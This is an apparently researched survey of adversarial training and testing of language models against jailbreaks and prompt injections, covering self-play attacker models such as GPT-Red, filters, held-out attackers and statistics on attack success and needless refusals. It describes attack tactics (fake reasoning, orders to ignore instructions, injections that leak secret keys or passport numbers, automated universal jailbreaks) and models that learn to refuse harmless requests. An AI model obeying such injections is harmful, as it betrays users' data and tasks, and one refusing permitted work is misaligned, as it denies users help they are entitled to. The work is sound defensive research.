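The best early evidence for prepared attacks comes from *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), a follow-up to *Beat the AI*. Bartolo and colleagues used the human-written questions from the earlier study to train a question generator based on the language model BART. For each passage, the system picked a likely answer and wrote a question to match. Six question-answering models then answered each question, and the researchers kept it if at least five gave the intended answer. If fewer did but at least two agreed on another answer, the researchers changed the label to that answer. They discarded the remaining questions.

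They trained RoBERTa first on about 315,000 of these synthetic questions and then on the human-written ones. Crowdworkers then tried to write new questions that a randomly assigned model would get wrong, without knowing which model they had. They succeeded 8.8% of the time against this model and 17.6% of the time against a RoBERTa trained only on human-written questions. The synthetic data therefore helped against new questions written by people, as well as the generator's own.

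Adding another 1.5 million synthetic questions from other Wikipedia passages didn't help further. People fooled that model 12.3% of the time, although its scores on stored test questions were almost the same. Synthetic questions were a poor substitute for human ones. A model trained on 87,598 unfiltered synthetic questions scored 44.1 on the questions that had fooled BERT, while one trained on human-written data scored 65.3. Filtering the synthetic questions and using more of them narrowed the gap from 21.2 points to 6.6. The generator was therefore most useful for producing more examples of skills that the human-written questions already covered.

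*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to jailbreaks. The researchers assumed a developer had seen only one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. Llama-3.1-70B summarized the strategy behind each example and wrote up to 1,000 imitations with different harmful goals. The researchers then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter filter on these imitations and on harmless user messages.

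The filter cut the average success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of altered versions by 93.6%. One alteration replaced the ciphers seen in training with Morse code. The models the filter protected are now old, and the attackers didn't adapt to the filter, so these percentages don't predict how it would do against a current, determined attacker.

The experiment is more useful for comparing the effects of the attack-writing model's strength and the number of attacks it writes. Peng, Michael and colleagues held the number of attempts fixed and used generators with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Attacks succeeded about 40% less often against the filter trained with the strongest generator than against the one trained with the weakest, though the improvement wasn't steady across generators. In a separate test, going from no imitations to 1,000 per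 strategy cut the average success rate from 12% to about 1.3%. The researchers repeated examples to keep the total amount of training data constant, so the improvement came from more distinct attacks rather than from longer training.

A stronger generator therefore reduced successful attacks by a factor of about 1.7, and more imitations reduced them by a factor of about nine. If a developer already has an example of a new trick, a weak model that writes many versions of it may be good enough. But the generators in this experiment only had to imitate tricks, and a weak model's disadvantage is likely to be much greater when it has to invent them.

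### Weak and strong training attacks compared

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) more directly compared training on attacks of different strengths, using language models that classify text, for example as spam or not spam. The weakest attack added ten random tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of the text, trying new ones until the classifier made a mistake. GCG, the gradient-based search, was the strongest. A third attack, BEAST, built up a more natural string without using the gradient.

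Training on GCG gave good protection against the weaker BEAST attack for models of every size. Training on random tokens gave much less protection against GCG. In the smallest models, GCG's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited even less. So protection, like attacks, seems to transfer more easily from strong to weak than the reverse.

The result for larger models is discouraging for anyone who wants to train a capable defender on crude attacks. Howe and colleagues suspect that simple improvements are enough to bring a small model's failure rate down from nearly 100%, while a large model starts with a lower failure rate and needs more sophisticated defenses. But most of these attacks are strings of meaningless tokens aimed at classifiers. A weak attacker model writes coherent text that uses some of the same tricks as a strong one, so training on its attacks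 may protect better against stronger attackers.

Protection also depended on where the attack string appeared. After training on strings at the end of the text, large models kept most of their protection against strings placed 90% of the way through. No model reliably resisted strings at the beginning, even though the attack method was the same. The test of strings at the beginning used only one training run per model, but its result is consistent with Anthropic's experience that training against injections in tool results didn't protect against instructions in pasted text.

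### Training attacker and defender together

Self-play keeps the attacks up to date as the defender learns. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrote a plain request to get past the defender, which answered the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate model judged the outcome, and reinforcement learning updated the shared model from both roles.

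Half of the 26,000 starting requests were harmful and half were harmless. The attacker could win by getting a harmful answer or by making the defender refuse a harmless request. If each part of the reward is worth one point, the defender's score is as follows.

| Request after rewriting | Defender's response | Reward for harmlessness | Reward for refusing correctly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
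| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Answers without causing harm | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Gives a safe answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The attacker's score is the opposite of the defender's, apart from small extra rewards. The attacker earns one of these for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless.

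Liu and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of the game, the defender responds safely to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy. In that version, a refusal scores zero and an unsafe answer scores less than zero. The defender could refuse everything, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least zero. If any prompt gave the defender a lower score than that average, the attacker would switch to it. Every response at equilibrium therefore scores at least zero, which means the judge rates it safe.

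The guarantee is much weaker in practice. Training usually stops when the attacker can't find a better attack, even though one may exist, so with a weak attacker it can stop while $g$ is still large. The proof also assumes that the judge is right, and a defender that refused everything would satisfy the guarantee.

Liu and colleagues compared training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on fixed attacks with training it by self-play. In some runs, they also mixed in ordinary examples to preserve the model's conversational ability.

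| Training of Qwen2.5-14B | Success rate of WildJailbreak attacks | Win rate in ordinary conversation against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 74.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks and ordinary examples | 50.5% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and ordinary examples | 37.2% | 38.1% |

Self-play produced the more robust defender both times. The defender trained on fixed attacks had scored almost perfectly on those attacks, so that score was a poor guide to its performance on others. Self-play took roughly 45% more time than training on fixed attacks when neither included the ordinary examples. However, the starting requests and the test attacks both came from WildJailbreak, so the test wasn't fully independent of the training.

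The attacker's tactics also stayed more varied in self-play. No tactic accounted for more than 30% of its attacks, whereas one tactic accounted for 86.3% when the attacker trained against a fixed defender. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) also note in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that training the two sides together can produce more robust defenders.

The protection was much weaker against X-Teaming, which uses GPT-4o to plan attacks over several turns and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to carry them out. Its success rate against the 14-billion-parameter defender fell only from 76% to 66%, while the success rate of PAIR, which works within a single turn, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The small improvement against X-Teaming may be because the training attacker's ability limited what the defender could learn. But the self-play attacks had only one turn, so the defender's lack of practice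 with long conversations could also explain it.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Wallace and colleagues used self-play on a far larger scale. They converted ordinary training tasks for AI agents, such as browsing and coding, into settings where an attacker can change one piece of outside text. Each round of training for indirect injections works like this:

1. The system picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
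2. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender and submits a final attack. The system discards the drafts.
3. Programs and judge models check that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns no reward.
4. The system inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from there.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
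6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker's and defender's rewards usually aren't exact opposites. For example, if the defender ignores the injection but abandons the user's task, neither earns its reward. This gives the defender a reason to keep working rather than stop whenever a text looks suspicious.

For jailbreaks, the score depends on how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red is trained to raise this score and the defender to lower it. The system rejects attacks where the attacker supplies the harmful material and only requests a translation, because the translation wouldn't give the user anything new.

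In smaller test runs, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose as it discovered a strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist that strategy. The attacker began with crude orders to ignore earlier instructions and only later used fake reasoning. A frozen attacker that could write only the crude orders would never have given the defender practice against the later attacks.

Wallace and colleagues compared three attackers for training a small GPT-5-series defender to resist direct injections. The first was a frozen model that wrote attacks from a prompt, the second was a frozen model that could also test its attacks on the defender, and the third learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust. That attacker was stronger and also better adapted to the current defender, so we can't tell from this experiment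 how much each advantage contributed.

Training against a single defender often led the attacker to settle on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different strengths, which forced GPT-Red to search for each one's weakness. When the defender was not updated during training, the attacker became good at beating that defender but did worse against others.

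Some attackers also learned to exploit badly written rules. In one case, the operator's instructions banned symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the checking program counted as a violation. If a developer trains on examples like this without reviewing them, the defender may learn to refuse reasonable requests.

### What happened to GPT-5.6

OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-5.6 differently from the defenders in the self-play runs. Wallace and colleagues write in their announcement that they finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate injections for GPT-5.6's training. Neither the announcement nor the paper makes clear whether GPT-Red kept adapting its attacks as GPT-5.6 learned. If it didn't, GPT-5.6 was successfully trained on fixed attacks from an attacker that had become strong through self-play. A developer might then need to train only the attacker against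 a model that learns alongside it, and could reuse its attacks to train several defenders.

According to the announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust version, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Fake-reasoning attacks, which OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought", succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On the paper's version of that test, the share of attacks resisted rose from 5.2% to 95.9%. On OpenAI's hardest direct-injection test, Sol fails one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

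Those are large improvements, but GPT-Red or closely related attackers wrote the attacks in five of the six direct-injection tests in the paper. A result like 0.05% therefore mainly measures resistance to the attacker used in training. GPT-5.6 also improved on the sixth test, TensorTrust, a collection of attacks that people wrote for an online game.

The 0.05% failure rate is also an average over a broad set of attacks. GPT-5.6 fails on 4.1% of the paper's fake-reasoning attacks, about 80 times as often, though grading errors may account for some of that. Even at 0.05%, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

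In another test, closer to the problem of training on weak attacks, Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on data held out of training: one dataset from each main type of task, and all the agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the unseen attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best one.

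So training on weaker attacks can give substantial protection against stronger ones. But GPT-Red wrote both the weaker and the stronger attacks, which probably share many of its patterns, so the test gives much less evidence about how a defender trained on a weak model's attacks would fare against a strong model's. The remaining failure rate, between 11% and nearly 50%, is hundreds of times higher than the headline 0.05%, although these tests deliberately used difficult attacks.

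Yin and colleagues' independent attacker, which had not been trained against Sol, broke 16.7% of the GitHub scenarios on it. Those were indirect injections, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%. Still, it shows that a small attacker with a different training history can find failures that remain after training on GPT-Red's attacks.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red for about six months, and GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways. The paper doesn't include a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The robustness training used prompt injections, so the results are not evidence about jailbreaks.

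### How attack and defense scale with computing power

Live training needs a lot of computing power, and attackers can spend more too. Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time against classifiers with different amounts of adversarial training. The results roughly follow

$$C_{\text{attack}}\propto C_{\text{defense}}^{\,s}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation and $s$ was below 1 for every model size they studied. If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a developer who spent four times as much on adversarial training would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. If both sides doubled their spending, the attacker would succeed more often.

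Larger models also took more computation to attack than smaller models given the same level of computation for adversarial training. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could gain the advantage if this trend continues, but that is an extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters.

The exponent also doesn't account for how often each side must repeat its work. In these experiments, the attacker had to search for a new string for every input, while the developer trained the model once. A jailbreak template that works on many requests removes the defender's advantage, because the attacker can find it once and share it with thousands of people.

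Developers who lack the compute for continuous self-play can train in rounds. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 new attacks to a growing pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples, mixing attacks from the pool with ordinary examples from the original data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. This took only 1,000 new attacks in total, but each batch targeted the latest version of the model. Keeping old attacks in the pool also lets the model continue practicing against them.

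OpenAI uses a similar cycle for its Atlas browser agent. When its automated attacker finds a new class of injection, the company trains an updated agent, prioritizing attacks that currently work. OpenAI can also imitate attacks observed in real use and feed them into the same process. It still considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully solved.

### The cost in needless refusals

A model can become harder to attack just by refusing more requests. Liu and colleagues tested a version of latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's activations, on Llama 3.1 8B. The trained model blocked nearly all harmful requests, but the share of harmless, dangerous-sounding requests it answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, that share fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. With self-play, both models still answered about 95% of these harmless requests.

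Rewarding the defender for answering harmless requests wasn't always enough to stop it refusing them. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 without letting it reason privately before answering, it answered only 52.8% of the harmless requests disguised to look like attacks, compared with 93.6% when it could reason privately. Private reasoning made little difference for Qwen2.5-14B, so a developer can't assume that a method will produce the same refusal rate in another model.

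Filters make it easier to limit refusals of harmless messages, because the developer can adjust the threshold for blocking a message. Peng, Michael and colleagues set their filter's threshold to match the original system's refusal rate, and in the test the filter blocked only slightly more harmless messages than that system did. But the harmless messages for training and testing both came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, so the filter may block more messages from users whose requests look different.

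Even a small increase in the refusal rate on harmless requests matters because most requests are harmless. If training adds half a percentage point to that rate and one request in 10,000 is an attack, the defender will refuse about 50 more harmless requests for every attack it faces.

Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 kept its general capabilities and that they tested for needless refusals, but don't publish the figures for refusals. For injections, the defender's reward for finishing the user's task should help keep it from giving up too easily.

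That reward doesn't cover every kind of overcaution, because documents sometimes contain instructions that the user wants the model to follow. Someone may ask a coding agent to follow the installation steps in a program's manual, or ask an email assistant to do what a colleague's message requests. If every instruction in the training documents is an attack, the defender may learn to ignore any instruction it finds in a document. A developer should therefore pair attacks with similar documents whose instructions are legitimate, and reward the defender for following those instructions.

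## Testing whether the protection lasts

GPT-5.6's low failure rate on GPT-Red's attacks leaves open how the model would do against an attacker that had no part in its training. A developer can find out with tests in this order:

1. Before training starts, set aside whole attackers, along with some tools and kinds of task.
2. Attack the trained defender with a stronger attacker than any used in training.
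3. Let an attacker adapt to the finished defense, and rerun the stored attacks too.
4. Pay skilled people to attack it.
5. In the same round of tests, check that the defender still does ordinary work well.
6. Repeat all this when a stronger attacker or a new version of the defender appears.

### Holding out whole attackers

Setting aside a random tenth of the attacks for testing isn't enough. The same attacker wrote the other nine-tenths, so a defender that has only learned that attacker's patterns will pass the test with a low ASR. The ASR will be much higher when the defender later faces other attackers.

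OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows a gap of this kind. OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra. On indirect injections from GPT-Red's automated tests, the failure rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, a factor of 18. On attacks from Gray Swan's public contests, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, which would be a factor of only about 3.5 per attempt if the attempts were independent. Training with the GPT-Red approach probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Gray Swan chose contest attacks that work on many models.

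The choice of attacker can change which model looks safest. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's indirect attacks had average success rates of 3.77% on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. But the small attacker in *Climbing the Hill* broke Luna about twice as often as Terra.

These are recent published figures for injections, with the attacker's connection to the defender's training.

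| Defender | Attacks | Connection to training | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red tests, direct | OpenAI also trained with the GPT-Red approach | 0.01% per attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red tests, indirect | OpenAI also trained with the GPT-Red approach | 0.21% per attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Contest attacks | Written by outsiders | 8.5% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Contest attacks | Written by outsiders | 1.0% within 15 attempts |
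| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Contest attacks | Written by outsiders | 9.2% within 15 attempts |

The last two rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which reports between 24% and 53% for most other developers' models. Anthropic later released Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Even the contest attacks may not be fully independent of the models' training. Dziemian and colleagues share the attacks on each company's models with that company, so attacks from earlier rounds, or similar ones, could have ended up in training data. The resulting benchmark is also biased against models that contestants attacked directly. These models tend to do worse because the attacks were tailored to them, so Anthropic leaves them out of its comparison.

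In each fixed jailbreak test of Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. A developer who does this should report the two halves separately, since a combined failure rate of 5% could mean 0% on the training attacker and 10% on the held-out one. The held-out attacker also shouldn't share a base model or a library of strategies with the training attacker, because the two may then attack in similar ways.

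### A stronger attacker on the same scenarios

If every test attacker is about as capable as the training attacker, the developer can't tell whether the defender is robust or just hasn't faced a strong attacker. Developers often first notice this mistake when someone upgrades the attacker and the attack success rate jumps.

Anthropic tested models against a weaker and then a stronger version of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. In each of 40 coding scenarios, the weaker version made 200 attempts to get the model to follow a planted instruction. Gray Swan trained the stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. The models had reasoning switched on, and Anthropic's filters for prompt injections were off.

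| Defender | Older Shade, per attempt | Scenarios broken | Newer Shade, per attempt | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

A developer who tested Opus 5 with only the older attacker would have concluded that it resists 97% of attempts, but the newer attacker succeeded more than 90% of the time.

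The newer figures don't predict what will happen to ordinary users. Both versions of Shade trained on the scenarios used in the test, which an outsider normally couldn't do, and an outsider who made 200 attempts would risk detection. But both attackers had the same advantages, so comparing them gives strong evidence that a low attack success rate can reflect a weak attacker. Turning on the injection filters cut the newer attacker's success rate to 12.80% against Fable 5.1 and 18.21% against Opus 5, but it still broke 36 of the 40 scenarios for Fable 5.1 and all 40 for Opus 5.

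The 9.26% and 56.87% figures for Fable 5.1 mainly measure an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead when a filter flags a request as possible cybersecurity misuse. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests in the older test and about 64% in the newer one, and every successful attack in both tests was against it. Fable 5.1 had no failures in the 369 and 2,826 requests it answered, but those attacks may have been weaker because the filter had already diverted the requests it flagged. Anyone who tests a system with several parts should record which part answered each request.

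Attackers can also be strong against one family of models and weak against another. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a Shade test on 85 recorded agent tasks and warns that comparisons between developers need caution because the injection attacker had trained against Claude models. A developer can check an attacker's strength by running it against the defender from before adversarial training. The attacker counts as stronger for this purpose only if it beats that version more often than the training attacker does with the same number of attempts.

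### Attacks regenerated against the trained model

Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini show how misleading it can be to test a model on old attacks. To build the training data for Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues created varied conversations in which the model used tools such as email. They ran three automated searches for planted text that would make the model leak private information, then used another model to turn the successes into thousands of variations. To produce the training answers, they added a warning about private data to the prompt and kept the replies that completed the user's task without obeying the planted text.

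The researchers first tried 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The prompts used five tools that weren't in the training data. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

They then reran the searches against Gemini 2.5 itself. TAP uses only the target's replies, while Actor-Critic also uses the probability that the target will take the harmful action. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that raise this probability. Each figure below is the share of test conversations in which that search's best attack leaked a passport number.

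| Tool and search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%, so the training seems to have given real protection, especially against meaningless strings of tokens. But the best attack on the calendar tool still worked nearly every time, and TAP found it with half as many queries as it had needed on Gemini 2.0. The 18% and the 94.6% aren't strictly comparable, because one is an average over many stored attacks and the other is the success rate of the best attack in one scenario. Shi and colleagues still conclude that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped after the first test.

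The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. TAP's success rate nearly halved for email and hardly changed for the calendar, which is a good reason to hold out tools as well as attackers. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 is also more capable than 2.0. Shi and colleagues think this made the improvement against attacks in ordinary language smaller.

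The researchers also tested a warning, placed after the retrieved text, that told the model not to reveal private information. It cut TAP's success rate on the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2% against the adversarially trained model. With the same warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial training. Most of the protection in this scenario therefore came from the warning, though it would get in the way of users who want the model to share their data.

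Developers should rerun the old attacks even when they have new ones. In an earlier experiment, Shi and colleagues tried three search methods against eight defenses for Gemini 2.0. Unadapted attacks did better than attacks adapted to the defense in eight of the 24 combinations. The researchers suspect that some defenses gave the search poor feedback without making the model robust. If old attacks beat new ones, the adaptive search has probably failed, and its low attack success rate isn't evidence of safety.

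A model can look almost perfect against fixed attacks and still be vulnerable to adaptive ones. Reflection planted one standard message, in which the attacker pretends to be the user, in 949 test runs based on AgentDojo and 560 based on AgentDyn. The message never worked on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and it worked on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 at most 0.2% of the time. The same three open models had very low resistance to Google DeepMind's agent swarm, which adapts its attacks.

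### Months of human testing

Without skilled testers, a developer's testing finds only the failures that its automated attackers can trigger. The developer usually learns that it missed something after release, when an outsider reports an attack unlike anything in the tests.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, described in early 2025, filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs. They are a useful case because language models wrote most of their training data. Anthropic listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and the models turned the list into training examples, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. In the first test of a prototype, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused far too many harmless requests.

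A revised version let through 4.4% of 10,000 model-written jailbreaks, compared with 86% for the unprotected model, and raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system in a week-long challenge. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The automated test had measured how often typical model-written attacks work, so it couldn't rule out the existence of one very good attack.

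The 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because attackers had beaten the earlier filters by splitting up or disguising harmful content. Anthropic reports over 1,700 hours of human testing and a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute then described an automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack requires only feedback on whether the filter flagged each attempt. Because it triggers many flags, developers are more likely to stop it by monitoring whole accounts than by judging each message alone.

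Testers should also try long conversations. VentureBeat reports that the testing firm Promptfoo's jailbreak success rate against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% over several turns. That model is now several versions old, but a test using only single prompts would have missed most of the problem. OpenAI tested Astra against automated multi-turn attackers that it had built from internal red-teaming exercises and kept out of training. Astra did better against them than earlier models had, which is stronger evidence of generalization than its results on GPT-Red's attacks.

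Once a model has been trained on a tester's attacks, that tester's next attacks are no longer a fully independent test. Reflection commissioned 1,500 hours of outside red-teaming and trained Beam on failures from the earlier rounds. A developer that does this should hold back some testers until the final version.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a defender withstands $n$ independent attempts without a failure. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the rate $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

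$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 attempts, the bound $p$ is about 1%. The earlier formula, $1-(1-p)^k$, then bounds the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in $k = 1{,}000$ attempts. A success rate of 0.05% per attempt, for example, gives a 39% chance.

| Test attempts without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
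|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

A developer needs about 300,000 tests without a successful attack to show that an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has at most a 1% chance of succeeding even once. Few developers can afford to have human testers run that many, which is one reason to limit how many attempts an attacker can make.

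Real attempts aren't independent, and this affects the two calculations differently. The formula for repeated attempts overestimates the risk when some scenarios are much harder than others. For the strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 that The Decoder reported, it would predict a 99% success rate within 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 63%.

The same clustering makes a test with no successful attacks less reassuring. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as a browser agent in 110 environments, with ten attack attempts in each. With all safeguards on, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true attack success rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. But if the ten attempts in each environment would all succeed or all fail, the test has only 110 independent results, and up to 2.7% of similar environments could plausibly be breakable. Testers learn more from a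 fixed number of attempts when they spread them over more scenarios, as long as each scenario still gets enough attempts to reveal a weakness.

The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Anthropic developed the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, not against Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. Testing with stored attacks, however many, cannot bound the success rate of an attacker who adapts.

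The 3 in $3/n$ becomes 4.7 if the test finds one success and 6.3 if it finds two. Shade succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 in computer-use tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.22%, three times the measured 0.07%. Shade succeeded five times against Opus 5 in the same test, and Anthropic rightly treats the difference as noise. A developer needs about 2,300 attempts on each model to reliably distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 2% one.

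### Checking ordinary usefulness every time

A developer who measures only attacks may mistake a less useful model for a safer one. The sign of this is a falling ASR together with more refusals or unfinished tasks. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, like Llama 4 Maverick in the web-agent test, has a low ASR partly because it gets little done. In Reflection's AgentDyn-based test, only 4.6% of the fixed attacks on it succeeded, but it completed just 21.7% of the tasks without any attack.

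The developer should also measure how many tasks the defender completes during attacks that fail. Beam's completion rate on the AgentDojo-based tasks was 87.6% without attacks and 86.9% with them, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate dropped from 85.6% to 67.5%. An attack that makes an agent abandon its task harms the user even if the attacker's goal isn't met, but a judge that checks only for that goal will count the attack as failed.

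A model can keep a good general score while getting worse at particular kinds of request. Shi and colleagues checked that Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked alongside other top models on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. That makes a large general loss unlikely, but few of those people would be asking an agent to act on instructions in an email. Reflection would have missed most of Beam's caution about harmless requests if it had tested only ordinary messages. Beam answered 94.7% of a sample of 100,000 real chatbot messages, but complied with only 81.5% of harmless requests on topics related to safety.

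Developers also need large samples to detect small changes in how often a model refuses ordinary messages. If the refusal rate is 2.3%, they need roughly 15,000 messages for each version to reliably detect a rise of half a percentage point, or fewer if both versions answer the same messages. Reflection's AgentDyn-based test had only 60 ordinary tasks, so a change of five percentage points was a difference of three tasks.

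Switching to another model is also a drawback, because the user gets an older model's answer. In the contest benchmark, Opus 4.8 answered about half of the coding runs meant for Fable 5.1. Those runs contained attacks, so the share is probably much lower in normal use, but a developer should measure it.

### Repeating the tests as attackers improve

Attackers keep getting stronger after a model is finished. If a developer tests only at release, the published attack success rate (ASR) will increasingly understate the real one.

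Opus 5's results on the contest benchmark show roughly how quickly such a number can go out of date. By the release of Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the chance that an attack would succeed against Opus 5 within 15 attempts had risen from 2.0% to 4.8%. For Fable 5, it had risen from the 2.8% given in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* to 6.5%. If the rate for Opus 5 on the original 28 scenarios had stayed at 2.0%, the nine new ones would average over 13%.

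This doesn't measure decay cleanly, since the test conditions had changed and some of the new material became usable only because Anthropic stopped reporting results for older models that contestants had targeted. The two versions of Shade provide a better comparison of attackers, but they don't give a monthly rate of decay. To measure that, a developer could keep one version of the defender unchanged and run each new attacker against it with the same scenarios and number of attempts. Running one unchanged attacker against each new defender would separately show whether the defense is improving.

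Developers and testers already update their attacks often. Dziemian and colleagues planned a new contest every quarter. Gray Swan had held six rounds by August 2026, including one each in June, July and August, according to Reflection's list. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company has strengthened its defenses against cybersecurity misuse with every launch since February 2026, and that it used jailbreaks from automated red-teaming to improve GPT-5.6's defenses. OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. It still reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on new models to check that old weaknesses haven't returned.

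Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1, so an annual test would miss several generations of both defenders and potential attackers. A sensible minimum is to repeat the automated tests for each new version of the defender and whenever a clearly stronger attacker becomes available, and to repeat the human testing when the defender gets new tools or a new kind of safeguard.

Repeated tests are comparable only if the settings stay the same. Gray Swan found that some Claude runs labeled as having reasoning off had used reasoning, because the default setting had changed. Anthropic had already published the affected figures in system cards. A developer should save the exact model version, reasoning setting, filters and judge with every result. If any of these changes, the developer should rerun the previous defender alongside the new one.
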